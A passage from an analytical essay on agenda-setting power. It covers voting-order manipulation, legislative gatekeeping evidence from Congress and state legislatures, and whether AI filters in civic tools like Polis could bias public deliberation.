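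The power to propose partly consists of the power to block. The Rules Committee keeps other options off the agenda by refusing votes on amendments, which turns the leaders' bill into a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Romer and Rosenthal also trace the agenda setter's power to excluding alternatives, which they compare to the barriers that keep competitors out of a market.

### Choosing the order of votes

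Someone who can neither remove an option nor add one may still decide the result by choosing the order of votes. Suppose three residents have to choose between a park, a library and a clinic:

- Ana prefers the park, then the library, then the clinic.
- Bo prefers the library, then the clinic, then the park.
- Cy prefers the clinic, then the park, then the library.

Ana and Cy prefer the park to the library, Ana and Bo prefer the library to the clinic, and Bo and Cy prefer the clinic to the park. Majority preference is circular, so no option beats both of the others.

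The residents vote on two options, and the winner then faces the third. This is the amendment procedure, which the US Congress and the British Parliament use. The result depends on the order of the options and on whether residents vote for the one they like better in each pair or look ahead to the final vote.

| First vote | Option held back | Winner if voters don't look ahead | Winner if voters look ahead |
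|---|---|---|---|
| Library against clinic | Park | Park | Clinic |
| Park against clinic | Library | Library | Park |
| Park against library | Clinic | Clinic | Library |

The option held back always wins when voters don't look ahead, but it can lose when they do. In the first row, Ana, Bo and Cy can see that the library would lose to the park in the second vote, while the clinic would beat the park. The first vote is therefore effectively between the park and the clinic, and Bo and Cy choose the clinic. Whoever sets the order can still produce any of the three results, as long as she knows how the residents will vote.

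An option that beats every other one-on-one, as the median voter's favorite does when options lie on a single line, wins under the amendment procedure in any order. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, point out that such an option is less secure under the successive procedure, which many European parliaments use. Members consider options one at a time and adopt the first that a majority prefers to all the options still to come. Suppose three residents want to spend $3, $6 and $9 million on parks, and the middle one prefers $3 million to $9 million. If $6 million comes first, it fails because only she prefers it to both of the others, and $3 million then beats $9 million. If $6 million comes second or last, it wins.

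This kind of control seems uncommon in practice. Bredereck and colleagues searched real voting data for cases in which a different order could make a chosen option win, and found very few. They assumed that voters don't look ahead. The example of Ana, Bo and Cy shows what can happen when majority preference runs in a circle, but it doesn't indicate how often that happens.

The person who sets the agenda can do more if she also writes the proposals and can wait for each result before choosing the next one. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study a setter who makes a proposal in each of a fixed number of rounds. If a majority accepts it, it becomes the new default, and the default after the last round takes effect. The voters look ahead, and the setter can't bind herself to later proposals. One of their examples has four policies and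 three voters:

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Setter | W, X, Y, Z |
| Voter 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| Voter 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| Voter 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

The default is Z, and there are three rounds. The setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and each proposal passes because voters 1 and 3 vote for it. Yet every voter prefers the original default, Z, to the final outcome, W.

The voters can't stay at Z because they can't trust one another to keep refusing. If Z were still the default in the last round, voters 2 and 3 would accept Y. With two rounds left, the setter could get from Z to X. In the first round, therefore, accepting Y leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer W, so they accept Y even though they foresee the setter's next move.

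Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favorite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except her favorite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. In their spatial model, this is almost always true when policy has three or more dimensions. It is also true whenever the setter can attach payments to her proposals, and then three rounds are enough under majority rule. A setter can make a simple issue manipulable by bundling it with others, including settled ones.

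The condition usually fails when policies lie on a single line. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, an earlier version of the paper, that if one policy beats all the others, the problem is manipulable only if that policy is also the setter's favorite. On the scale used here, a setter at 0.4 who starts from −0.2 reaches 0.2 in one round and can get no further even with a hundred rounds. The setter's power also depends on having a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite models without one, in which the setter is severely limited because any decision can be reopened, and they conclude that a setter may gain by inventing a deadline.

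The city's filter can't do any of this because it picks its 20 proposals once, before anyone votes. A filter that released submissions one at a time, seeing the result of each vote before releasing the next, could do nearly the same without writing any proposals itself, if the 400 submissions included the ones it needed for each step.

### An AI system that objects and gives reasons

Suppose a resident submits a finished proposal to move a policy from 0.7 to 0, and the city's AI system replies, "I object, because the change is too large." Is the system a gatekeeper or a veto holder?

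Whether the system's objection counts as advice or gatekeeping depends on what happens to the proposal next, not on how the objection is worded. If the proposal still goes to a vote, the system has only given advice. If the objection keeps it from a vote, the system has acted as a gatekeeper, however good its reasons, and the policy stays at 0.7. If the resident can revise her proposal and resubmit it, she is in much the same position as the floor facing a veto. She can come back with 0.1, which the system can safely let through because residents face a list-only vote.

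The explanation matters because the veto model assumes that the floor knows what the veto holder will accept. A resident who gets a bare refusal can't tell whether 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 would get through, and she may give up. She can learn the limit from an accurate reason, but an inaccurate one could leave her worse off. A system that chooses as if its ideal point were 0.4 does better if she believes it will accept nothing below 0.3, because 0.3 is closer to 0.4 than 0.1 is. She can check by submitting 0.1 anyway, if the rules let her try more than once.

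But only she can bargain with the system. If she gives up, the other residents never learn that anyone wanted to change the policy. If she comes back with 0.1, they see that proposal and not the original, which most of them would have preferred. For them the system is still a gatekeeper, even if she experienced it as a veto. They would be in the floor's position only if they could see both the proposal and the objection and respond with their own revision. That would give them more to read, and the city installed the filter to reduce their reading.

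## Evidence that blocking moves outcomes in legislatures

To measure a real gatekeeper's effect, a researcher would need to know what the floor would have done with each blocked bill, but the floor never voted on those bills. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner, 2023) compiles records of about 1.02 million bills introduced in US state legislatures between 2011 and 2023. The median bill died without any vote.

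Counting the bills that got through doesn't show whether blocking changed outcomes. *Final Passage Votes* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005) reports that in the 108th Congress (2003–2004), the House tax committee, Ways and Means, sent 64 bills to the floor, 61 of them sponsored by members of the Republican majority. Only two of the three Democratic bills passed the House, and both concerned relations with Burma. This looks like gatekeeping, but the committee may have dropped other Democratic bills that the floor would have rejected anyway, in which case dropping them changed nothing.

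Researchers therefore study the votes that did take place. The gatekeeping model predicts who should win and lose those votes, so researchers can test it against the results and draw conclusions about the bills that never reached a vote.

### Roll rates

A party is rolled when a measure passes even though most of the party's members voted against it, and its roll rate is the share of votes in which this happens. Researchers often calculate the rate from final-passage votes, in which a chamber adopts or rejects a bill as a whole.

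On the scale from −1 to 1 used earlier, suppose the floor median is at 0, the majority party's median is at 0.4 and the minority party's is at −0.4. With an open floor and evenly spread status quos, each party has a roll rate of 40%. If the majority's median member becomes the gatekeeper, the majority's roll rate falls to zero. The minority's roll rate rises to 67% because the gatekeeper blocks many of the bills the minority would have supported.

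Cox and McCubbins found that House majorities come close to the model's prediction. Carson and colleagues summarize their results as showing that final-passage votes almost never roll the majority party. The pattern has continued. Shor and Kistner found that fewer than 0.5% of final-passage votes in Congress rolled the majority between 2013 and 2021.

A roll is a failure of gatekeeping, so a low roll rate shows only that few failures occurred. It can't show how many bills the gatekeeper stopped, or whether there was anything to stop.

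### What preferences alone can produce

Krehbiel makes the main objection to roll rates in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007). He built a baseline model in which members vote on their own preferences, with some randomness, and party labels have no effect on how they vote. He concluded that researchers who rely on roll rates overstate party influence, especially the majority's. He also reported that House data are consistent with the nonpartisan model.

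A much cruder model shows part of the reason. Suppose eight legislators, five from the majority party and three from the minority, vote by tossing coins, and a bill needs five votes to pass. The bill passes in 93 of the 256 possible outcomes. Most of the majority party votes no in 10 of those 93 cases, and most of the minority party votes no in 19. The majority's roll rate is therefore 11% and the minority's is 20%, although nobody blocked a bill or pressured a member. The larger party has more votes, so a bill is less likely to pass without its support.

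Coin tosses alone still leave the majority's roll rate well above zero, but an election can bring it down to zero. Suppose the median of an open floor is at −0.2, and the floor has already moved every policy there. An election then brings in a new majority party with its median at 0.4, and the floor median moves to 0. Every bill now moves a policy from −0.2 to 0. Everyone to the right of −0.1 votes for these bills, including most of the new majority, so the majority's roll rate is zero. If the minority's median is at −0.4, every bill rolls the minority. A researcher who saw only those votes might conclude that the majority had a very effective gatekeeper, even though it had none.

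Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data. To separate these two, researchers need a prediction on which they differ, and individual members' roll rates may supply one. Carson and colleagues worked out how often each member should vote against a bill that passes. If only preferences matter, the rate should rise with a member's distance from the floor median, equally on both sides. If the majority's median member is a gatekeeper, the rate should stay at zero for everyone between her and the floor median. With the numbers used here, the predictions are:

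| Member's ideal point | Roll rate with an open floor | Roll rate with a gatekeeper at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | 67% |
| −0.2 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% |

Carson and colleagues tested this on the House before and after the 1994 election, when Republicans gained 52 seats and took control for the first time in forty years. Control over which bills reached a vote switched parties, while many members on both sides kept their seats. The researchers counted a member's losses only when the member voted against something that passed, known as rolls, because losing on a bill that fails doesn't show that a gatekeeper let something through. Besides final passage, they looked at votes on special rules and on the compromise texts negotiated with the Senate. They concluded that the majority party does influence the agenda, and that Republican leaders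 used their control over it much as Democrats had.

This is better evidence than a party's overall roll rate because it distinguishes the majority members who should lose from those who shouldn't. But the open-floor column depends on status quos lying evenly on both sides of the median. In the example where every policy started at −0.2, a member at 0.2 would have a roll rate of zero without any gatekeeper. An election that changes 52 seats can create the same imbalance by moving the floor median. Carson and colleagues tried to control for changes in members' preferences but had to assume where the status quos were.

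### Clinton's test

Clinton used the prediction, worked out earlier, that the floor median and the majority party's median vote the same way on every bill that passes. Testing it didn't require him to locate any status quo. Researchers estimate members' ideal points from their votes, placing members closer together the more often they vote the same way. If a researcher uses only the votes that passed bills, the two medians should therefore have the same estimated ideal point.

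Most earlier tests estimated ideal points from every recorded vote and then used the distance between the medians to explain how much a legislature achieved. Clinton argued that this was circular, because a gatekeeper who decides which votes happen also affects the ideal points estimated from those votes.

He used successful final-passage votes in the House from the 90th to the 106th Congress (1967 to 2000), leaving out unanimous ones, which don't show where members differ. That gave him between 142 and 458 votes per Congress and 4,256 in all. He also left out votes on amendments and procedure, because the theory doesn't rule out failed amendments that divide the medians, and because members may cast such votes for reasons other than policy.

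The medians were distinguishable in all seventeen Congresses. The gap between them ranged from 0.44 in the 104th Congress to 0.79 in the 90th, on a scale where members' ideal points have a standard deviation of 1. In the 106th, the gap was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.55.

Clinton also estimated a cutpoint for each vote, the position of a member who would be indifferent between the bill and the status quo. The theory implies that no cutpoint should fall between the two medians, but 5.9% to 25.6% did, depending on the Congress, and Clinton regards these shares as lower bounds. In the worked example, an open floor would put 40% of the cutpoints there and a perfect gatekeeper would put none, so the House falls in between. But the 40% depends on an invented spread of status quos, so it can't serve as a real benchmark.

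These figures are hard to reconcile with the near absence of rolls. If members voted exactly as the spatial model predicts, the majority party's median member would vote against every passed bill with a cutpoint between the medians, and each of those bills would roll the party. Noise may explain part of the discrepancy. Clinton's statistical model allows members to depart from their usual voting pattern, and he warns that the cutpoint estimates are unstable. His main test is the distance between the medians.

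His data also suggest that rolls are rare because the average bill passes by a wide margin. In his sample, it received between 302 and 332 votes, depending on the Congress. A bill with 320 votes has at most 115 members against it. It can roll the majority party, which has at least 218 members, only if nearly all of those opponents belong to that party. Bills with this much support would rarely roll the majority, whoever controlled the agenda. Clinton also points out that the median voter theory does even better by this standard, since a majority of the chamber supports every bill that passes.

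The result counts against the exact form of the theory, but Clinton is cautious about concluding more than that. A crude model will never fit perfectly, and political scientists haven't agreed on how large a gap would be a serious failure. Forcing several kinds of disagreement onto one left-right line could also create a gap. The gap remained when he repeated the test with only domestic bills that didn't appropriate money, and again without bills passed under suspension of the rules, but votes can be divided in many other ways.

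Clinton ran the same kind of test on pivot theory, the nonpartisan account developed by Krehbiel and by David Brady and Craig Volden, in which filibusters and presidential vetoes limit what can pass. The theory's prediction also failed. The senators it implied would be indistinguishable were distinguishable in every Congress from 1967 to 1989. So the test doesn't favor pivot theory over the partisan account, and Clinton did not intend it to settle that dispute.

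### The same legislators under different rules

A better approach is to find legislators who work with a gatekeeper on some bills and without one on others. In *Party Power or Preferences?*, Cox, Kousser and McCubbins (2010) found two such cases, in California and Colorado. They argue that a majority party can influence outcomes by controlling the agenda even when members' preferences stay constant. Kousser also described the evidence in *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule* (2010), an essay that calls for changing California's rules.

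California's legislature guarantees each bill a vote in the committee that handles its subject, and another on the floor if it gets that far. Between these votes, each chamber's Appropriations Committee puts any bill that would cost the state $150,000 or more a year on a list called the Suspense File. The committee deals with a hundred or more of these bills in a single hearing. The night before the hearing, majority party leaders meet with the committee's chair and staff to decide which bills will get a vote, and the rest die without one. Leaders can remove committee members who resist, and four state senators lost their seats on the committee in 2005 and 2007.

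Cheaper bills skip this gate, so the same legislators in the same session vote on some bills that leaders have screened and on others that they haven't. Cox and colleagues compared the two groups in the California Assembly of 1993–94, which had a Democratic majority. They counted a bill as moving policy right if members to the right of center were more likely to vote for it than members to the left. Kousser reports these results:

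| Bills that passed the Assembly | Moved policy right | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Screened through the Suspense File | 8 | 8% |
| Not subject to the Suspense File | 84 | 14% |

The difference is in the direction the gatekeeping model predicts, but it amounts to only about six bills. The percentages imply about 100 screened bills, so a 14% rate would have meant about 14 bills that moved policy right instead of 8. With counts this low, the gap of six percentage points is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it.

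Kousser acknowledges that the two groups of bills differ, since one group costs more by definition. He doesn't think the higher cost should make those bills more controversial, and the average votes were similar, at 60–13 for screened bills and 61–10 for the rest. Cox and colleagues also compared screened bills with unscreened bills that came from the same committees and had the same fiscal labels, and found much the same result.

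Another difference, which is harder to remove, is that leaders often amend a bill before letting it off the Suspense File. The committee then votes on the amended version, so a bill that would have moved policy right may have survived in a form that no longer did. The gap between 8% and 14% therefore combines the effects of blocking and rewriting, whereas a pure gatekeeper can only block.

The comparison also bears on Clinton's complaint about ideal points. Cox and colleagues found the two parties far apart, with very few members in the middle, when they mapped the Assembly using only screened bills, but found many more moderates when they used unscreened bills. Moderate Democrats had voted with Republicans when they could, and the leaders had given them fewer chances to do so on expensive bills. A researcher who used only the screened votes would have overestimated how much the parties disagreed.

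In the 1980s, Colorado's Republican leaders used a Rules Committee to stop bills that moderate Republicans and the Democratic minority wanted to pass, as Kousser recounts in the Los Angeles Times' *Let the majority rule* (2010). A coalition of 23 groups proposed a constitutional amendment called GAVEL, for "Give a Vote to Every Legislator", and voters approved it in 1988 by 72% to 28%. Committees now have to vote on the bills they receive. The Colorado Senate Republicans' *There Isn't an Option to "Pull" a bill in Colorado* explains that any bill a committee reports goes on the chamber's calendar in the order received, so leaders can't kill it by leaving it off.

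Kousser writes that in the next session, more center-left coalitions formed and policy moved toward the center. Most of the members had not changed. CPR News' *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?* describes a 2011 paper by Mike Binder and Vlad Kogan that treated GAVEL as a natural experiment partly for this reason. If the same people pass different bills after losing a gatekeeper, their preferences are less likely to explain the change.

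GAVEL also prohibited caucus positions, so party members could no longer commit themselves, through a vote in a party meeting, to support or oppose a bill. Moderate Republicans therefore gained access to the floor and were freed from one source of party pressure at the same time. Either change could have produced more center-left coalitions, and comparing the sessions before and after can't separate their effects. The distinction matters for Cox and McCubbins's argument that parties rule mainly by controlling the agenda and only secondarily through discipline.

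In both states, fewer bills rolled the majority and more rolled the minority when there was agenda control, according to Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, a set of unsigned graduate-student notes on the paper. The notes also report that the majority did far better than the minority with or without a gatekeeper. This limits the effect that blocking could have had, because most of the majority's advantage remained without a gatekeeper. It doesn't follow that persuasion by party leaders must matter even more than formal powers, as the notes infer. In the coin-toss example, the larger party had a lower roll rate with no persuasion at all, and members who agree with one another will widen the gap.

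### When the rules stay the same

If blocking power lowers majority roll rates, those rates should be lower in chambers where the majority has more of it. Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman tested this with 1999–2000 data from all fifty states, as Shor and Kistner report. They found lower majority roll rates where the majority party chose committee members and committees could block bills. Jackman later found that this power is weaker where the whole floor approves committee members or can pull bills out of committee.

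*Stalemate in the States* measures policy change instead of rolls. It finds less change in states whose rules let a majority party act as gatekeeper, even after accounting for how far apart the other institutions with a veto were on policy. Policy change is a more direct test of the theory than rolls are, because a gatekeeper protects existing policies. But states differ in many ways besides their rules, and a party strong enough to control policy may also be strong enough to write itself favorable rules.

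Shor and Kistner followed the same chambers over time, which removes many of the fixed differences between states. Their data include 687,415 floor votes from 2011 to 2023. On average, 1.2% of these votes rolled the majority party, but the figure was 1.6% under Republican majorities and 0.4% under Democratic ones. The most striking case is the New Hampshire House of Representatives, where the majority party's roll rate rose and fell with control of the chamber:

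| Period | Majority party | Majority roll rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2012 election | Republican | 4.5% |
| 2013–2014 | Democratic | 0.9% |
| After the 2014 election | Republican | 20% |

Rules about committees and calendars rarely change from one session to the next, so they can't easily explain a swing of this size. Colorado is even harder to reconcile with the theory. GAVEL applies to whichever party has the majority, yet Shor and Kistner found that bills rolled Republican majorities more than ten times as often as Democratic ones. One party's majority can evidently have a much lower roll rate than the other's without having more power to block.

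Members' preferences explain some of the variation. Republican majorities with wider internal disagreements had higher roll rates. Their leftmost third voted for bills that rolled the party on 1.8% of votes, compared with 0.4% for their rightmost third. Bills with only Democratic sponsors were especially likely to roll the Republican majority. Krehbiel would expect all of this. But if everyone voted by their position on a single left-right scale, the rightmost Republicans would never have joined Democrats against most of their own party. Some did, so left-right preferences don't explain everything either.

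Aldrich and Rohde's theory of conditional party government fits the evidence no better. It implies that a majority will suffer fewer rolls as the parties move apart, but Shor and Kistner found that Republican majorities suffered more rolls as the parties in the same chamber moved apart. They suggest that today's Democratic state majorities behave like the cartels Cox and McCubbins described and Republican ones do not, but they have no explanation for the difference.

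A low roll rate is therefore poor evidence of a strong gatekeeper. A high one doesn't prove that the gatekeeper lacks power, because leaders can have the right to block and choose not to use it, as Boehner did with the tax bill in 2013. Political scientists still disagree about where a majority's advantage comes from. Howard and Provins (2026), in *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design*, list three possible sources: the committee gate, access to the floor calendar, and the chamber's median member acting as agenda setter. The first two are ways of blocking, but in the third the majority party has no special control over the agenda.

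### Does blocking win elections?

If a party blocks bills to protect its reputation, as Cox and McCubbins argue, a good record should help its candidates and rolls should hurt them. Fortunato and Monroe tested this in *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House*, using 7,289 observations of House races. After controlling for incumbency, campaign spending, each district's presidential vote and other factors, they found no direct effect of the majority's agenda control on how its candidates did.

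They then re-estimated the relationship with every model their data allowed. When they used the majority's roll rate, fewer than one model in 1,000 gave a negative effect that came close to statistical significance. The result also held when they looked only at incumbents, predicted victory instead of vote share, or gave more weight to votes taken shortly before an election.

The large number of races makes this look more conclusive than it is. All of a party's candidates in a given year share the same party record, so the data contain only as many different records as there were elections, and those records are very similar. Fortunato and Monroe note that majorities win so many final-passage votes that a reader might reasonably regard the remaining variation as noise. If majorities almost never fail, researchers have little chance to measure how much failure hurts the party in elections.

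Even if the effect is truly zero, leaders may still block bills because they believe voters care, or because they like the policies they are protecting. The finding weakens Cox and McCubbins's explanation of why leaders block bills, but it leaves open whether blocking changes policy. Only whether blocking changes policy matters for the city's AI filter, since the filter has no elections to win.

### How strong the evidence is, and how large the effect

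The causal evidence is moderate at best. California and Colorado provide the most direct tests, because largely the same legislators behaved differently with and without a gatekeeper. In both states the difference was in the direction the theory predicts, but something else changed at the same time as the gatekeeping. Roll rates are weaker evidence because preferences, party size and elections can all produce similar figures, and Clinton's test rejects the idea of a gatekeeper that never lets a divisive bill through. Most of these results would fit either a gatekeeper that usually blocks divisive bills but sometimes lets one through, or a legislature in which blocking matters only on some issues.

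The measured effects are small. In California, the share of passed bills that moved policy against the majority's wishes was six percentage points lower when leaders could screen bills, a difference of about six bills in one chamber over two years. Even among the bills that leaders couldn't screen, only 14% moved policy right, so most of the leftward tilt in passed bills had some other source.

These counts may understate what a gatekeeper can do. The Suspense File holds the most expensive bills, so six of them may matter more than six ordinary ones. Legislators may also not write bills that they expect leaders to block, and those bills appear in neither group. However, some of the California effect probably comes from leaders rewriting bills rather than blocking them. These studies measure who voted for a change or how often change occurred, not how far a policy moved, so they can't confirm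 or refute an average shift like the 0.16 in the worked example.

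## Whether AI filters meet the conditions of the model

An AI filter could shift policy without writing any proposals if four things are true:

1. Proposals reach people only through the filter.
2. The proposals it rejects lean one way.
3. Some of those proposals would have won a vote.
4. People find it hard to reverse a rejection.

Outcomes would then move toward the filter's lean, as they do with the gatekeeper in the model. How hard it is to reverse a rejection depends mostly on the procedures around the filter. The other three premises concern filters themselves, and researchers have measured parts of each.

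Outcomes don't necessarily drift when a filter's rejections lean one way, even if some of the rejected proposals would have won. Suppose a filter rejects 40 proposals, 30 that would move policy left and 10 that would move it right, each by the same amount. If only four of them would have won, two from each side, their effects cancel and outcomes don't drift. Outcomes drift only if the rejected proposals that would have won lean one way. To show that, researchers need to know how people would have voted as well as what the filter removed.

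### Where selection happens in real systems

Polis is an open-source website that governments and civic groups use to consult the public, and its selection process is unusually well documented. A Polis conversation works like this:

1. The organizer poses a question and writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of their own.
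3. The organizer can accept a submitted statement, reject it or leave it alone. Under strict moderation, participants see only the statements that the organizer has accepted. Under permissive moderation, they see every statement until the organizer rejects it.
4. Software chooses which of the available statements each participant sees next.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyzed records from 119 of these conversations. Of the 115 with a known policy, 59 used strict moderation. In the 112 conversations that he could classify by size, participants submitted 37,366 statements and organizers rejected 45% of them (16,926). A few large conversations account for much of that figure. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations short enough for participants to finish and 30% in longer ones. Polis doesn't tell authors whether the organizer accepted their statements.

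An accepted statement can still go almost unseen, because the software gives each one a weight that determines how likely it is to be shown next. The weight is higher for new statements, for statements that separate the opinion groups, and for statements that many people agree with and few pass on. If two statements have 30 votes each and are otherwise alike, one that everybody agreed with gets 961 times the weight of one that everybody disagreed with. A bug turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. In the longer conversations, the median participant answered only 15% of the statements available. But the weighting mostly hides statements that people have already voted against, so it is less likely than moderation to hide a statement that would have won.

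Strict moderation on Polis fits the first premise well, but the gatekeeper there is normally a person. Systems that have an AI select the options usually have it write them too. One example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024 and which helps small groups find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Participants first write their opinions. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, then drafts candidate group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Participants see the winner, or a few of the top candidates, and write critiques that go into another round.

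The Habermas Machine has positive agenda control because it writes every option. It also contains a filter. If it drafts 32 statements and shows one, people never see the other 31.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues also have an LLM write the options, but they choose among them by a rule designed to prevent bias. They collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy and reduced them to five statements. The procedure looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, adds it to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats. If 20 or more people would all give some unlisted statement at least a certain rating, the rule guarantees that at least one of them is matched with a listed statement she rates at least that highly. The guarantee assumes that the LLM predicts people's ratings perfectly, which no LLM does. The paper contrasts this method with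 earlier systems, which were pure filters because they could only pick from statements users had written.

Governments have a similar use for LLMs in public consultations, which can bring in more responses than officials can read. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, surveyed the research in mid-2024 and found that there were few published results and that ministers had promoted the idea more than researchers had. They point out that summarizing involves selecting. An official who receives a summary can still open the original responses, so the first premise holds only to the extent that she relies on the summary. She presumably relies on it a good deal, since the tool is meant to save her the reading.

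Lazar and Manuali also describe Recursive Public, a project that came closer to agenda control. It collected statements about AI policy on Polis, used an LLM to summarize and group the arguments, and produced a list of priorities. Participants then deliberated in depth on one of them.

The closest real counterpart to the city's ballot is participatory budgeting, in which residents propose public projects and vote on which ones to fund. Fish and colleagues note that these voters can choose only among projects already proposed. An AI system that screened those projects would be a pure filter, but there seems to be no published evaluation of such a system.

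### Whether the rejections lean one way

Researchers could test an LLM directly for bias by giving it several hundred real proposals and comparing its rejection rates for different viewpoints. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the evidence for bias is indirect.

Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024) ran the most similar experiment, reported in *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*. They gave Mixtral, an LLM, the Polis moderation guidelines and had it judge statements from five conversations, one in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and four in New Zealand. Human moderators had removed 583 of the 1,648 statements. They scored Mixtral with F1, which combines the share of its rejections that matched the moderators' with the share of the moderators' rejections that it caught. A perfect score is 1, and the best of eight prompts scored 0.24 on average. With that prompt, Mixtral rejected about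 6% of the statements that moderators had accepted.

Judging from the Bowling Green scores, the model rejected roughly 36 of the 607 statements the moderators had accepted and caught only about 50 of the 289 they had removed, partly because moderators also remove duplicates, which the model struggled to detect. Bhatia and Sukthankar didn't break the errors down by viewpoint, so the wrongly rejected statements could have come mostly from one side or evenly from both. The moderators' decisions are also an imperfect standard, since moderators may favor one side themselves.

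An earlier experiment on the same Bowling Green conversation suggests where a lean might come from. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) asked a version of Anthropic's Claude to vote on every statement, then compared its votes with those of the two opinion groups Polis found among residents. Claude's votes differed from both groups' but were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive group. This doesn't establish a lean in moderation, because a model that votes like one group could still apply the moderation rules evenly to both.

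*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measures mistaken rejections, though in general content moderation rather than the screening of proposals. It reports how the false-positive rate, the share of harmless text that a model wrongly flags, changes when the text has a prefix about a political topic or party. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Prefix | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
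|---|---|---|---|
| Politics in general | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Democratic | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Republican | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.06 |

All three models made more mistakes with the Republican prefix than with the Democratic one. The difference is clearest for GPT-3.5, but it is still small. Among 200 harmless proposals with a Republican association, GPT-3.5 would wrongly flag two or three more than usual, compared with about one more among 200 with a Democratic association. Newer models have replaced all three, and the newer models' errors may be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

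A small bias matters much more when the filter has to reject almost everything. Suppose the city's filter gives each of the 400 submissions a quality score, and the scores follow a bell curve. Half the submissions would move policy left and half right. On average, the filter scores one side a fifth of a standard deviation higher for no good reason.

| Filter's task | Proposals left from the favored side | Proposals left from the other side |
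|---|---|---|
| Remove the 20 worst | 192 | 188 |
| Keep the 20 best | 12 | 8 |

If an AI scores one side's proposals slightly higher on average, removing only the worst submissions leaves the two sides almost equal in number. Keeping only the top 20 produces a lopsided ballot, because a small gap in average scores leads to a large gap in how many of the highest-scoring proposals come from each side. If the gap in averages were half a standard deviation, the ballot would have 15 proposals from one side and five from the other. Low error rates in moderation are therefore weak evidence that a model would choose a ballot fairly.

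Summaries have received more careful study than shortlists. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) evaluated 18 LLMs as summarizers of public opinion, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For one part, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked each participant whether her opinion differed from most people's in the US, and counted those who said yes as a minority. They then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

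Every model captured minority opinions less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers compared randomly chosen groups of opinions instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the result. They also defined minority opinions a second way, using software to find responses with unusual content. The average gaps were then 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, although the two methods identified mostly different people.

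These numbers have three limitations. A small AI model trained on human ratings did the scoring, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own judgments, though for the best general-purpose LLM the correlation was about 0.20. People who saw themselves as a minority also tended to write less confident answers, such as saying that they weren't sure and needed more data, and a vague opinion is harder for any summary to capture. Finally, the study measured how fully a summary covered an opinion, so an opinion with a low score may still appear in the summary, whereas a filter removes a rejected proposal entirely.

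Bias can also be unrelated to viewpoint. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that a speaker's place in a parliamentary debate could affect her chance of appearing in an LLM's summary of it. Summarizing in stages reduced that bias. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study of 18 LLMs as evidence that summaries of public opinion also depend on input order, but that study found no meaningful effect of order.

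By contrast, the Habermas Machine's first group statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, according to Tessler and colleagues. After participants wrote critiques, the revised statements gave minority opinions too much weight. LLMs therefore do not inevitably neglect minorities, and the design of the system around the model can reverse that neglect.

A filter that neglects minority opinions mostly removes proposals that would have lost a majority vote, so it also lacks the lean that the argument requires. The result stays about where the median voter wants it, though minorities lose the chance to persuade other voters. The best evidence that LLMs systematically omit proposals concerns ones that were unlikely to win. There is much weaker evidence of a partisan lean, which could move outcomes away from the median.

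### Whether rejected proposals would have won

When a filter keeps 20 proposals out of 400, it will almost certainly remove some that would have won. If it chose at random, it would have a 95% chance of removing the most popular proposal. A filter that favors neither side, or a careful human committee, would therefore satisfy the third premise. Researchers need to find out whether the filter removes more of one side's would-be winners than the other's.

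The city could run an experiment to test whether the filter changed the outcome. It would take a random sample of rejected proposals, remove any that duplicate something on the ballot, and add the rest to the ballots of randomly chosen residents without marking them as rejected. Any that got more support than the proposals the filter had chosen would probably have won. Comparing how many of those came from each side would show which way the filter moved the outcome. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on an AI filter.

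The closest evidence comes from Gelauff's study of human moderators. Under permissive moderation, people can vote on a statement before the organizer rejects it, and Polis's exported data still include those votes. Gelauff found 1,212 rejected statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, and compared each with statements from the same conversation that had the same number of votes. The rejected statements got 9.3 percentage points less agreement (95% interval 4.4 to 14.1). Most of the difference came from people passing. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which could have been chance.

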